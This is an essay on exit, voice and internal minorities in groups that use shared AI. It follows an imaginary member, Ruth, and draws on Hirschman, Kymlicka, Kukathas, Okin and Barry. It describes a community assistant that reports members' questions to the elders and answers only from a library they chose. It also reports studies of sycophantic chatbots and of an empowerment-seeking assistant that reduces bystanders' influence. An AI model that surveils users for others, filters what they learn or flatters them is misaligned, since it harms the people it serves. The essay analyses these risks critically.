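# Exit rights and dissenting members when AI empowers families, communities or nations

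## Leaving, speaking up and the power of a group over its members

Families, religious communities and states have some power over their members. A member who disagrees can try to change the group from inside or leave. Political philosophers have argued for decades about how much protection the freedom to leave gives, mostly with religious and ethnic minorities in mind. Shared AI systems raise a new concern, because a system that makes a whole group richer or better organised may also help the group keep dissenting members from leaving, watch them and overrule them.

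In an imaginary case, Ruth is 19 and lives in a closed religious community of about 400 people who make furniture. The elders run the school and hand out the jobs, and for the past year they have run an AI assistant that every household uses. It prices orders, plans deliveries, tutors the children and answers questions about anything from back pain to scripture. Income is up by a third. The elders have spent the money on a clinic and new houses, and Ruth's parents live in one of the houses.

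Ruth wants to train as a nurse, and she thinks women should have a say in how the elders spend the common fund. Two years ago she was one of three people who could keep the workshop's accounts, so the elders had a practical reason to listen when she complained. The assistant now keeps the accounts. It also sends the elders a weekly digest of members' questions, and after Ruth asked about nursing colleges, an elder visited her parents. When she asks what happens to people who leave, the assistant draws its answer from a library the elders chose. Her wages go into the common fund, which pays nothing to anyone who leaves. No locked gate or rule keeps her there, but buying the assistant, which paid for the clinic, has also made Ruth easier to ignore and less able to leave.

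The same pattern could occur outside a village or a religious community. A father who administers the household's assistant could read his daughter's questions, and a ministry that supplies one assistant to a whole country could read its citizens' questions.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for Ruth's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. His later *Exit, Voice, and the State* restates the book's starting point, which is that people who are unhappy with an organisation either stay and complain in the hope of improving it, or take their business elsewhere. Exit means leaving, or having the option to leave. Voice is any attempt to change the group from inside, including grumbling, voting and protest. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a member put off leaving and try to fix the group first.

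Exit and voice can work against each other. If the angriest members can leave easily, they go, and the group loses the people most likely to demand reform. But a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who might actually leave. Researchers use formal models of exit and voice to work out when a threat to leave strengthens a complaint. Ruth's more pressing problem is that leaving and speaking up have both become harder at once, which Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* describes as a sign of oppression.

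Hirschman built the scheme largely with customers and firms in mind. A shopper who dislikes a brand can buy another without explaining why. According to First Things' *Exit and Voice*, members of a family or a state normally have only voice in Hirschman's account. In a later essay with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman admitted that he had taken easy exit too much for granted. A firm that has invested time and money in training a specialised supplier must do so again if it switches, and the supplier loses its own investment, so both have reason to talk before they part. Ruth is in something like the supplier's position, since her schooling has prepared her for only one group.

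The same essay points out that voice gives the people in charge detailed information, while a silent exit gives them very little. If Ruth just left, the elders would know she had been unhappy, but they might never learn what she thought about the fund. With the weekly digest of questions, the elders can now find out who is discontented without having to listen to anyone's argument.

The idea of exit comes from markets, and applying it to cultures has drawn heavy criticism. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, reviews the objections and describes how a woman who leaves a minority community can lose her property rights, custody of her children, and her ties with family and friends. In some places, she has no wider society to join. Because members can lose so much by leaving, a legal right to leave may be worth little.

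Philosophers therefore separate a formal right of exit from a realistic one. A formal right means that nobody may stop a member from leaving, by law or by force. Kymlicka reports in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that the philosopher Joseph Raz asked for more than this, requiring that members know what the larger society offers and have the general skills to succeed in it. A realistic right, as this reference uses the term, also requires the means and the confidence to take up an alternative. Ruth has the full formal right, but her realistic right depends a good deal on what the assistant will teach her.

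Speaking up and leaving both involve power. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder say power is at work whenever people cannot reach their goals without influencing others or escaping others' influence. Ruth is trying to influence the elders when she argues about the fund, and she would be trying to escape their influence if she left for nursing college.

### Minorities within minorities

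Ruth belongs to an internal minority, meaning the members who have less power within a group. Religious dissenters, gay members, women and children are the usual examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010). Outsiders can find it hard to notice these members, because leaders who want concessions from the wider society have a motive to overstate how far their members agree.

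The group itself may also be weak, which makes the problem harder. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka shows three ways a state can strip a minority of power without violating any member's individual rights. It can settle the majority's people in the minority's homeland, redraw internal boundaries so that the minority loses every local vote, or run public life in the majority's language. His remedies include reserved land, self-government and long residency requirements before newcomers may vote. But he adds that a minority's own leaders can oppress its members as badly as the majority government can, so self-government needs checks on those leaders.

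Kymlicka divides a group's claims into internal restrictions, which limit its own members' freedom, and external protections, which shield the group from the decisions of the wider society. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe, had an internal restriction that accepted the children of men who married outside the tribe but excluded the children of women who did so. Québec's restrictions on the use of English are an external protection, since they bind outsiders in order to keep French alive. According to *Restriciones internas y protecciones externas*, a Spanish-language statement of the distinction, both kinds of claim can protect a community's stability, but internal restrictions guard it against dissent among its own members. Kymlicka's liberal theory accepts external protections and rejects internal restrictions.

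The same measure can protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley gives the example of a tribe that holds its land in common. Common ownership stops rich outsiders from buying the tribe out, as happened on American reservations when the government converted tribal land to individual ownership and white buyers made confiscatory deals and moved in. But it also leaves a member with no land of her own to sell to pay for a new start somewhere else. Kymlicka treats the loss of collateral for loans as a by-product of a legitimate protection. Halley replies that arguing over intentions gains nothing, because the constraint exists whether or not anyone intended it.

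Halley has the stronger argument here, at least about shared AI. Ruth's elders may have bought the assistant for a plainly external reason, to compete with large furniture companies, but their motive doesn't widen her choices.

Communities as closed as Ruth's, though, are unusual. Kymlicka writes that most minorities in Western democracies want full participation in modern life, and he names the Hutterites, the Amish and Hasidic Jews as exceptions. He also cites polls that found no statistical difference between national minorities and majorities in their support for liberal principles. Ruth's case is useful because the pressures in it are easy to see, but it should not stand for minority groups in general.

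### Counting a person's options

AI researchers have a measure called empowerment that describes Ruth's loss more precisely. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one and doesn't include confidence or status.

Ruth is in a corridor with two doors, one to the workshop and one to the road, and each always opens when she pushes it. She has one bit of power because she can reliably choose between two outcomes. Each doubling of the options adds one bit, so four reliable doors to different places give her two bits and eight give her three. If somebody bolts the door to the road, only one outcome remains and she has zero bits. She also has zero if both doors lead to the workshop, even if she is free to push either one. With the original two doors,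 if one push in ten sends her through the wrong one, her power drops to about half a bit.

The measure ignores how good the options are. A door to a room that Ruth would hate counts as much as a door to nursing college, which is a serious limitation. On the other hand, the 2005 definition counts what she could do, whether or not she ever does it, and this suits the subject well, because a right to leave can matter to people who stay. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, illustrate the idea with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The person with the key has more empowerment even if she never uses it. (The variant they compute depends on how people actually behave, so an exit that nobody ever takes could drop out of the count.)

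An AI that aims to increase empowerment can help people without first working out their goals, which is much of its appeal to researchers. But somebody has to decide whose empowerment it increases. Suppose such an AI must choose a work plan for 100 adults. Under one plan, 99 go from two options to four, a gain of one bit each, while the other, Ruth, goes from four options to one and loses two bits. An AI told to raise the members' total power would choose that plan, because the total rises by 97 bits, but one told to empower each member would have to reject it. Heitzig and Potham's power formula is a compromise between the two, since it adds up personal power but gives extra protection to the least powerful person.

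The conflict gets worse if "the group" means the community as a single actor whose choices the elders make. Such a community can promise a customer two years of work only if its workers stay for two years. Every member who might leave makes that option less certain, so it counts for less. An AI that maximised the community's options would therefore score higher if Ruth could not leave.

Yang and colleagues found a related effect in simulation. In small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes, they trained the assistant to increase only the user's empowerment. In 27 to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The simulated people followed fixed routines, whereas real people would adapt, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often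 this would happen in a village. But the simulations do show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without being programmed to harm them, which could happen to Ruth if the assistant served the elders.

### Four ways to tighten a hold

A group that becomes more capable can tighten its hold on members in four main ways, all of them already visible in Ruth's community.

1. Monitoring gets cheaper. Elders who want to know what 400 people are thinking would once have needed informants and a great deal of time, and a log of questions to a shared assistant needs very little of either. They can learn of Ruth's discontent before she has found anyone who agrees with her, and deal with her alone.

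2. The group controls information. Halley discusses religious groups that withdraw their children from public schools so that the wider society will not tempt them away. An assistant that tutors every child from an approved library could have the same effect, even if it taught mathematics very well.

3. The cost of exit rises. Prosperity is enough to do this, because the clinic and the family's new house are among the things that Ruth would give up. Older methods work through kinship: the political theorist Jacob Levy lists Mennonite shunning and the disowning of children who marry outside the group.

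4. The group depends less on any one member. Dependence means how much a group loses when a given member leaves or withdraws cooperation, and Ruth's bookkeeping once gave the elders a reason to keep her content. A state that needed fewer clerks and soldiers would likewise have less to fear from their resignation.

None of these is unique to AI, and an assistant that Ruth controlled could have the opposite effect, teaching her the chemistry she needs for nursing college and helping her put her case about the fund. Much therefore depends on what the elders are allowed to do with the system they share with her. One proposal is a floor, a guaranteed minimum of individual power that can't be overridden for the sake of gains to the group or to other members. Would such a floor, including the ability to leave, protect someone like Ruth?

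## Forecasts that AI will tighten or loosen a group's hold

How badly Ruth needs minimum protections depends partly on how AI changes communities like hers over the coming decades, and forecasters disagree about that. Pessimists expect AI to let a closed community shut out the rest of the world almost completely. Optimists expect a private AI assistant to give a dissenting member the knowledge and practical help she now lacks.

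### The sealed community

The most detailed pessimistic forecast ends with a group of Christian homeschoolers who still meet every week in the year 3000 and teach that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old. This scenario is offered as a possibility worth worrying about, and it assumes that several larger dangers have been avoided. AI systems do roughly what people want and don't seize power. No company head or president uses them to rule everyone else, so power stays spread among people much as it is now. Governments tax AI companies and share out the money, so nobody has to work to survive. The scenario also assumes that no central rule settles how far an AI may help people close themselves off. Governments neither make every assistant present opposing views nor give families and churches complete freedom to block them.

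According to this argument, the outside world becomes more manipulative even with all that good luck. Companies and political movements already test slogans and videos on their audiences, and AI lets them make and test far more. Fraud also gets cheaper. Suppose a personalised con costs a skilled swindler $5,000 in time and works on one target in 50. Each success then costs $250,000, so only rich people are worth targeting. If an AI can do the same work for $5, each success costs $250, and almost everybody is worth targeting. Parents would then have a better reason than they do today to shield their children from manipulation.

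This part of the forecast extends visible trends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly warns that people who no longer know whom to trust may retreat into ideological enclaves and fear that anything from outside is a sophisticated lie. But the danger justifies less filtering than the forecast requires, because a filter can block swindlers without blocking nursing colleges. Ruth's elders might use one filter for both purposes, and members might find it hard to tell which purpose a given block served. The elders would be choosing to do this, though, since protecting members from fraud doesn't require it.

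AI also makes it easier to shield members from mainstream culture. A family that wants to do this now has to check every book and film, find a different curriculum for each subject and live close to enough like-minded families. An AI could write thousands of novels that fit the family's values, teach university-level calculus without mentioning evolution, and scan every message a child sends for signs of doubt.

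Many American parents already look for alternatives to ordinary schools. *Classical Christian Education's Rapid Rise* (Juicy Ecumenism, 2026), citing Forbes, puts enrolment in classical Christian schools at more than 677,500 in 2023–24, with 264 new schools since 2019. According to a Census Bureau survey cited by Political Research Associates (2021), the share of households that homeschool rose from about 5.4% in spring 2020 to 11.1% that autumn, although this was during the pandemic. Parents' motives vary, with about 34% mentioning safety, drugs or peer pressure and around 16% saying they wanted to give specific religious instruction. These figures show demand for different schooling, but not how many parents want schooling that isolates their children from outside views.

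Some families adjust the AI itself. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Muslim families in Bangladesh, describes a woman who worried that people could become emotionally dependent on AI. She tried to control how it interacted with her family instead of banning it. The study also gives a reason to doubt that parents will stay in charge, since they can't easily use AI to restrict children who understand it better than they do. Some younger members described themselves as warier of AI-made content than their older relatives, and the people who understood AI better did more of the checking, including of fake Qur'anic material.

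Another claim is that isolation will no longer cause much financial hardship. Children from closed communities often struggle to earn a living because they lack ordinary qualifications and contacts, which gives their parents a reason to allow some contact with the outside world. If AI does the work and everybody has an income, that reason disappears.

The idea that a missing diploma will stop mattering is much more speculative, because it requires something close to the faster of two forecasts about AI to come true. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point out that growth in rich economies stayed near 2% a year through electrification and the spread of computers. People who expect fast change think AI could run the factories that make more AI and more robots, and see no reason for growth to stop at 2%. Cotra leans towards the second view and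 expects AI to beat the best human experts at any computer-based task by the early 2030s.

Even then, the effect on Ruth could go either way. Suppose the government pays every adult $1,500 a month. If the money goes into the common fund, the community can afford to live apart, but Ruth still has no money to leave with. If it goes into an account in her own name, she can pay rent from her first month out.

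The last ingredient is very long life. Cultures change partly because old people die and younger people with different experiences replace them. If medicine stopped ageing, the elders who made the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. No existing treatment comes close. Long lives would also give members more time to leave. Suppose Ruth's community of 400 has no births, deaths or converts. If one member in a thousand leaves each year, about 150 remain after 975 years. If one in a hundred leaves each year, almost certainly nobody remains. A sealed community could therefore last until 3000 only if it kept exit extremely rare or raised enough children to replace the people who left.

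### Beliefs that stop changing

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a formal model and simulations with language models to study a related feedback loop, in which an AI learns from people who are themselves learning from the AI. The hypothesis is that this loop entrenches what people already believe, reduces the variety of opinions and can eventually leave a whole population agreed on something false.

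*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds institutions to the loop. An institution influences its users, the users influence the AI, and the AI influences the institution, so norms change more and more slowly. Something like this could happen in Ruth's village. The elders choose the library, members learn from it, and their questions come to reflect what they learned. The elders then read the weekly digest and conclude that hardly anyone is interested in nursing. In the model, fixed values also spread further when they take hold among the best-connected people, who in a village would probably be the elders.

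These models support only part of the pessimistic forecast. They describe populations whose members become more alike, but the forecast of sealed communities depends on groups staying different from one another. If opinions converged strongly everywhere, a small religious community might dissolve before it could seal itself off. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that culturally diverse communities may suffer more from these effects but may also resist them better.

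AI companions could also slow change. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), people who have more of their relationships with AI may become insulated from other people's influence, which would weaken the social pressure to change norms. If Ruth took her complaints about the fund to a sympathetic chatbot every evening, she might feel better and never raise them with the elders, losing some of her voice in the group even though nobody had silenced her.

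### People who would rather not reconsider

Optimists say that few people would choose a sealed community if they thought carefully. They expect that people with enough time and good arguments would approach reflective equilibrium, where a person's particular beliefs and general principles fit together. Pessimists answer that many people don't want to reach it. Someone whose faith is central to her identity may care more about keeping it than about believing what she would believe if she knew more. If her AI told her that the faith was unfounded, she would switch to another AI.

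She could probably find an agreeable chatbot. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots from mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The experiments dealt with personal conflicts, so they are only indirect evidence about religion. An agreeable chatbot would also agree with Ruth. In the same study, flattering answers left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, which suggests that such a chatbot might push her to leave when voicing her dissent could still have worked.

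If an adult knows the alternatives and still prefers her parents' faith, an AI that helps her keep it does not wrong her. Forcing every assistant to argue with her would impose somebody else's idea of how a person ought to think. A closed community is also not necessarily dangerous to its neighbours. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* links eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 to fanaticism, which it defines as moral certainty combined with extreme tribalism and a readiness to use any means, including violence. A community can teach false beliefs for centuries without being extremely tribal or ready to use any means.

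Filters often restrict people who didn't choose them. In one version of the forecast, a pastor asks an AI how to keep a congregation faithful, and it recommends content filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt. Adults who adopt the plan choose it for their children too. By the time the children are old enough to choose for themselves, they may have no way of judging what the filter kept from them.

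*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) explains why their later consent would be weak evidence. It examines the view that a person should let an authority's judgement replace her own reasons. One objection is that this can trap people in irrational communities, because they have learned to trust the wrong authorities. According to the paper, the problem is worse with AI because its authority can be automated and self-reinforcing. If Ruth said at 19 that she trusted the elders' assistant, an outsider could learn little from her answer, because the assistant had helped to educate her.

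### A private assistant for someone who wants to leave

In the optimistic forecast, members use the same technology outside the group's control. Suppose Ruth borrows a cousin's phone and opens an assistant that the elders didn't set up. She could use it to find nursing colleges that accept students without a standard diploma, get help with the application, learn whether she has any legal claim to her wages and look for a room near the college. If she had grown up speaking a minority language, it could translate. None of this needs a breakthrough, and it would make her formal right of exit more realistic.

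The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a general case for such tools in *Liberal AI* (2026). Sunstein's "Choice Engines" would use AI to help people overcome poor information and predictable errors of judgement, while leaving the decision to them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that a personal agent could help protect people from manipulation and could help the weaker side when one party knows much more than the other. Ruth is the weaker side when she argues about a fund whose accounts she no longer keeps.

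Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that such a tool is most dangerous when it works, because people who find it usually right will stop wanting to overrule it. That is a fair worry about Ruth's later life, but a weaker objection when she is 19 and already depends on an assistant the elders control.

A more serious difficulty is that the elders may own every phone in the village. One answer is that total isolation is hard to maintain. Companies are unlikely to sell a chatbot that stops its users from ever talking to other chatbots, so most people will eventually come across an honest one, out of curiosity or by accident. If that chatbot thought Ruth was in a bad situation, it might persuade her to keep in touch until they had talked everything through.

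Pessimists reply that in a world full of manipulative AI, a sensible parent would have a trusted AI watch any conversation with an unfamiliar one. Much of the disagreement between the two forecasts is over this point. An honest chatbot that patiently talks a teenager out of her parents' faith looks a lot like a dishonest one that is gaining her trust so it can rob her. A monitor that blocked all patient persuasion by strangers would stop both, and many parents would be satisfied with it.

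Other optimists expect AI companies to refuse to build such shields, since the rules they publish for their models favour honesty and objectivity. But OpenAI's rules also rank the instructions of whoever sets up a service above those of the people who use it, so elders who set up a village assistant could probably limit what it discusses. A company that refused to let them might lose the sale to a competitor. A law could guarantee every member access to an independent assistant. This would be more reliable than leaving access to chance, but it would abandon the scenario's assumption of no central rule, and religious parents could ask why a state that permits homeschooling should forbid the AI version of it.

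### Aggregate goals and individual liberty

A broader forecast is that AI will do more to help people pursue goals for whole populations than to protect individual freedom. Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare. Liberals, in the sense used here, want each person to have an area of life in which others may not interfere. In practice the two views have mostly agreed. Equal rights for women, for instance, made people both freer and better off. The views conflict when somebody can pursue either welfare or freedom to an extreme. AI gives governments and companies much more power to reach whatever goals they set, and they can use that power against people who are in the way.

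This argument draws on the history of how much rulers depended on the people they ruled. Bronze weapons required scarce metal, so a small military elite could rule everyone else. Iron weapons, and later mass-produced guns, made rulers depend on large armies. Modern economies made them depend on skilled and educated workers too, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. An AI that did the work and the fighting would end that dependence, much as the assistant ended the elders' need for Ruth's bookkeeping.

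The part of the argument about dependence is more convincing than the part about aggregate goals, which fits Ruth's village less well because her elders never set out to maximise anybody's welfare. Still, the accounts record the extra income but not Ruth's lost options, so even well-meaning elders could keep trading such options for income without noticing.

People who make this forecast think that engineers can still change the outcome by building tools that protect individuals. Encryption is the standard example, since encrypting a message takes little computing power and breaking the encryption without the key takes an enormous amount. Similar methods could let Ruth run her own assistant on rented servers whose owner couldn't read her questions. This is the best technical answer to elders who control the network, but it fails if they take her phone or pressure her into giving up the password.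 Encryption also protects groups, so it could hide the elders' treatment of Ruth from everyone outside.

### How far a scenario can go

The story of the year 3000 shows that a community could become sealed without a rogue AI or a dictator, through choices that many parents would find reasonable. The story is useful because people who plan only for the larger dangers would miss this possibility. But a detailed story can feel more probable than it is. If each of its four steps had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24%, even if the four starting assumptions were certain. The 70% figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it with a measured one.

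A low total shouldn't reassure Ruth, because her problem doesn't depend on what happens by the year 3000. Cheap monitoring and control over information are enough to keep her from nursing college, and both are possible with present technology. The optimistic forecast is just as conditional, since it depends on her reaching an assistant that the elders don't control. Evidence about whether members can reach such an assistant, whether they have money in their own names and how many of them leave would do more to settle which forecast is closer to the truth than imagining more futures.

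## Philosophical arguments over whether freedom to leave is enough

Suppose Ruth does reach an assistant that the elders don't control, and it tells her, correctly, that no law or locked gate keeps her in the village. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would say that she was free before she asked. He argued in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and the book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that the freedom to leave is almost the only protection outsiders may demand for a group's members. His critics agree that members must be free to leave, but they doubt that this freedom is worth much to someone like Ruth, and they deny that it entitles the elders to treat those who stay however they like.

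### Kukathas's argument from conscience

The book's title compares a free society to a chain of islands. Each island is a community that lives by its own rules, which may be very illiberal. The society as a whole counts as liberal because people can move between islands. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) discusses the argument at length, and it can be summarized in six steps.

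1. Conscience comes first. People suffer when they act against their conscience, and some would rather die, so nobody should have to live in a way that she cannot in good conscience accept.
2. Consciences differ. Many people don't value equality or independent choice, and a state that imposed those values would be forcing them to live against their conscience.
3. People live by their beliefs in company with others. A religious or ethnic community is therefore an association, and its authority depends on its members' willingness to go on belonging.
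4. The freedom to associate includes the freedom to stop. A community that held members by force would violate the right on which its own authority rests.
5. A member who may leave and hasn't done so lives under an authority that she has not rejected, even if she has never thought about it.
6. Outsiders may therefore insist that members be free to leave, and on little else.

The sixth step gives the state very little to do. In 1992 Kukathas ruled out slavery and physical coercion. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, notes that Kukathas also held groups to the liberal ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, although nothing in his argument seems to require it. In a 2002 passage that Baccarini and Perhat quote, Kukathas accepts harsher consequences. He concedes that his liberal order could contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women, and that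 it would leave many vulnerable people, "particularly children, at the mercy of their groups". He tolerates these practices without defending them because he is even more reluctant to let a state decide what is right for people who disagree about it.

According to Fagan's *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, Kukathas thinks that only individuals have rights, and that cultural diversity is a reason not to give groups special rights. On this view, Ruth's elders could run the village more or less as they liked, but they couldn't claim the reserved land that Kymlicka would offer to some minorities.

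Much of the appeal of Kukathas's book comes from its defence of people who never question their way of life. Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review of the book, describes one of them, a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan. He knows little of the world beyond his district, but he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in not having his beliefs challenged. Another character, Fatima, is a wife and mother in a village she may leave whenever she likes. Kukathas counts her as free even if she has no idea that leaving is possible, because she hasn't rejected the life she has.

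The fisherman is a good counterexample to the view that only an examined life is worth living. But he and Fatima are both content, and a right to leave matters most to people who are discontented.

### Formal and realistic exit

Baccarini and Perhat therefore invent Meliha, whose husband decides everything in her life except the cooking and cleaning. She finds her village's rules outrageous, but she stays because she has never heard of anywhere different. Nobody has coerced her, yet she lives in the way that the first step of the argument says nobody should have to. In a second version, she learns about other places, but the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived it she would have no skills for earning a living. In both versions, Meliha has a formal right of exit but not a realistic one.

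Kukathas can reply that every choice involves giving something up, and that nobody has a right to leave without losing anything. An employer who raises a worker's wages makes it more expensive for her to quit, but it would be absurd to call that an injustice. Suppose she earns $20 an hour and could earn $18 elsewhere. A raise to $30 increases the cost of quitting from $2 an hour to $12. But the employer could create the same $12 gap without raising her pay, by persuading every other firm nearby to offer her no more than $8. She has a complaint only in the second case, even though quitting would cost her the same amount in both.

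So Kukathas is right that a high cost of exit doesn't by itself show that anybody has wronged Ruth. It matters whether staying got better or leaving got worse. The clinic resembles the pay rise, while an assistant that steers her away from nursing colleges resembles the deal with the other firms. Baccarini and Perhat say something close to this about Meliha, whose alternatives are all miserable because of her community's deliberate policies. (Even the pay rise gives the employer some power, though, since a worker who would lose $12 an hour by quitting will put up with more.)

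Kukathas also points out that the elders may sincerely believe that hearing about nursing colleges will lead girls into sin. He thinks that respecting conscience means respecting people who reject freedom of conscience as a value, and that the two sides should separate if they can't agree. Baccarini and Perhat answer that elders who keep a girl ignorant have gone beyond following their consciences in their own lives and are deciding how she should live hers. If conscience entitled them to do that, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also entitle them to lock the gate, or to stop a neighbouring village from doing things they consider sinful, both of which Kukathas forbids.

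That objection is strong against elders who hide the alternatives but weaker against those who merely decline to pay for a nursing course, because refusing to help someone leave is different from hindering her. Kukathas could also fairly ask how much power a state would need to check that every group had helped enough.

Another philosopher, Michael Otsuka, tries to keep separate societies while helping their members leave. In his scheme, even a theocracy must educate its young people well enough to choose among societies, and they must be able to leave without endangering their well-being. Otsuka admits that such schooling could threaten a strict community's survival. Baccarini and Perhat infer that the community's leaders would stop providing it, and they ask who would then have the authority to step in. They propose a constitutional state that guarantees everyone the ability to leave. They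 accept that some believers could not then fully follow their conscience, because it requires them to keep other people from developing that ability.

The reviewer in Policy reaches a similar conclusion, though he starts with much more sympathy for Kukathas. He would let associations discriminate by sex or religion and limit their members' speech. But he thinks exit has to be a real option. In a modern Western country, that means at least that everyone gets an education and that people who leave can find another way to support themselves. Ruth has some of that education, but her wages go into the common fund, so she would have no means of support if she left.

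### Okin on the members who most need to leave

Meliha is fictional, but the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that whole categories of real people are as badly placed as she is, and that they tend to be the ones with the most reason to leave. Her examples are girls and women in patriarchal groups, and she describes three ways in which such groups make it harder for them to leave.

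Unequal schooling, early marriage and upbringing can each make it harder for a woman to leave a group. If a group teaches its girls less than its boys, the girls grow up less able to earn a living elsewhere. A woman who married at 16 and has three children at 22 must either take them with her or leave them behind. A girl who has learned from infancy that her purpose is to serve a husband, and that obedience is a virtue, may not have the confidence to leave even if she has the money to travel.

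Ruth's brother has the same formal right to leave, but he can use it more easily. He drives the furniture lorry, so he has a licence, knows the nearest town and has met customers who might hire him. He also has less to complain about, since men already have a say in the common fund. If he and Ruth both threaten to leave, the elders will take his threat more seriously, which also gives him more say in the group. Okin argued, in part, that a woman who can't credibly threaten to leave is less able to change the group from inside.

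Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), where he disputes Okin's position and treats a woman's abilities as irrelevant to whether she is free to leave. In his view, she is free if nobody may stop her, just as a poor man is free to buy a yacht. The political philosopher Daniel Sharp, who cites the essay as a contrast to his own view, denies in *The Right to Emigrate* (2023) that the possibility of leaving makes an otherwise intolerable inequality harmless.

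Kukathas's position is consistent, but it changes the purpose of the right of exit. The right still limits the elders' authority, because it forbids them to drag Ruth back. It does much less to protect Ruth, and a state that declines to intervene because she can always leave is relying on that protection. Okin's argument is also limited, because it depends on facts that vary between groups. Most of it would not apply to a community that educated its daughters as well as its sons and married them at 25.

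### Groups that people didn't join

The third step of Kukathas's argument treats a religious community as an association. The legal philosopher Leslie Green objects in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) that people rarely join such a community the way they would join a chess club. They are usually born into it, and by the time they can judge it, it has given them their language, friends and idea of a good life. Giving all that up is risky and painful, so a member's freedom to leave doesn't show that the group respects her rights.

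In the 1998 paper Green compares groups with states. Most democracies let their citizens emigrate, and nobody thinks this entitles a government to censor them or jail them without trial. The freedom to leave a group could therefore replace a member's other rights only if leaving a group were much less risky than leaving a country, and for many people it is riskier. Sharp points out that emigrants needn't break their social ties. An engineer who moves from Lagos to Toronto can still phone her mother and find a church of her own denomination, while Ruth could lose her mother and her church by moving 20 miles.

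The comparison counts less against groups that can't use force. A state can imprison people who disobey, but on any liberal view the worst a church may do is expel them, so its members may need fewer rights against it than citizens need against a government. They would still need some if expulsion meant losing nearly everything.

The legal scholar Michał Dudek argues in *Krytycznie o „wyjściu”* (2014) that a state has two classes of citizen if it stays out of a group's affairs because members can leave. Ordinary citizens get the full protection of the law without doing anything, while members of illiberal groups must leave first. Dudek adds that politicians may find this arrangement attractive because it justifies doing nothing, which costs little. He cites the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, who describes the resulting choice as accepting all of a group's practices or somehow getting out.

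### Barry's three costs of leaving

A state that wants to make exit more realistic must decide which burdens of leaving are its responsibility. The political theorist Brian Barry, one of Kukathas's fiercest critics, divided these burdens into three kinds in *Culture and Equality* (2001).

Intrinsic costs are part of ceasing to be a member. A Catholic whom the Church excommunicates can no longer receive its sacraments, and no government could restore them. Associative costs arise when other people use their freedom to keep away from someone who has left, as when Ruth's old friends stop asking her to supper. A government could in principle order them to invite her, but only by taking away their freedom to choose their company, so Barry thinks it should leave them alone. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose. If Ruth had an outside job in a bakery and the owner, a member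 of the community, sacked her for leaving the community, a state could forbid the dismissal or make the owner compensate her.

An excerpt in Matravers and Pike's *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2003) gives Barry's general rule. Groups may make obeying unequal rules a condition of membership and may expel people who refuse, but anyone who leaves must be safe from "gratuitous losses". Barry would therefore let a church preach that women must obey their husbands, but not let its members beat up a woman who left.

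These categories are easy to apply in a city, where someone who leaves a church usually keeps her flat and her job, but Ruth's losses are harder to sort. The elders may say that sharing all property is part of the faith, so leaving empty-handed is intrinsic to leaving. Ruth may say that she did two years of bookkeeping and that withholding her pay is clearly an external cost. In *Hofer v. Hofer*, the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the colony against expelled Hutterites who wanted a share of its assets. One friend who avoids Ruth is only choosing whom to spend time with, but if 400 people who own every shop and spare room for miles all avoid her, she could be left without food or a bed.

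The assistant adds some obstacles to leaving that a state could reduce more easily. If it holds Ruth's school record and the only evidence that she can keep accounts, she would have trouble proving her skills to a college or an employer. A law requiring the elders to give her a copy wouldn't interfere with anyone's beliefs or friendships.

### Whether staying shows consent

A separate, very old argument concerns members who stay rather than those who want to leave. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because he thinks that by living in Athens all his life, when he was free to leave, he agreed to obey its laws.

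Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, describes the modern version and sets out to challenge it. On this view, if a woman stays in a group despite what looks to outsiders like harsh treatment, and nothing objectively stops her from leaving, the state should infer that she values her membership more than an end to the treatment, and leave the group alone. Weinstock says this policy of relying on exit dominated the philosophical literature at the time.

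Even a correct inference of this kind proves very little. Ruth may well care more about her parents and her faith than about having a say in the common fund. Her staying shows that she would rather live under the rule about the fund than lose her parents and her faith, but not that she accepts the rule, because nobody ever offered her the choice of keeping them without it.

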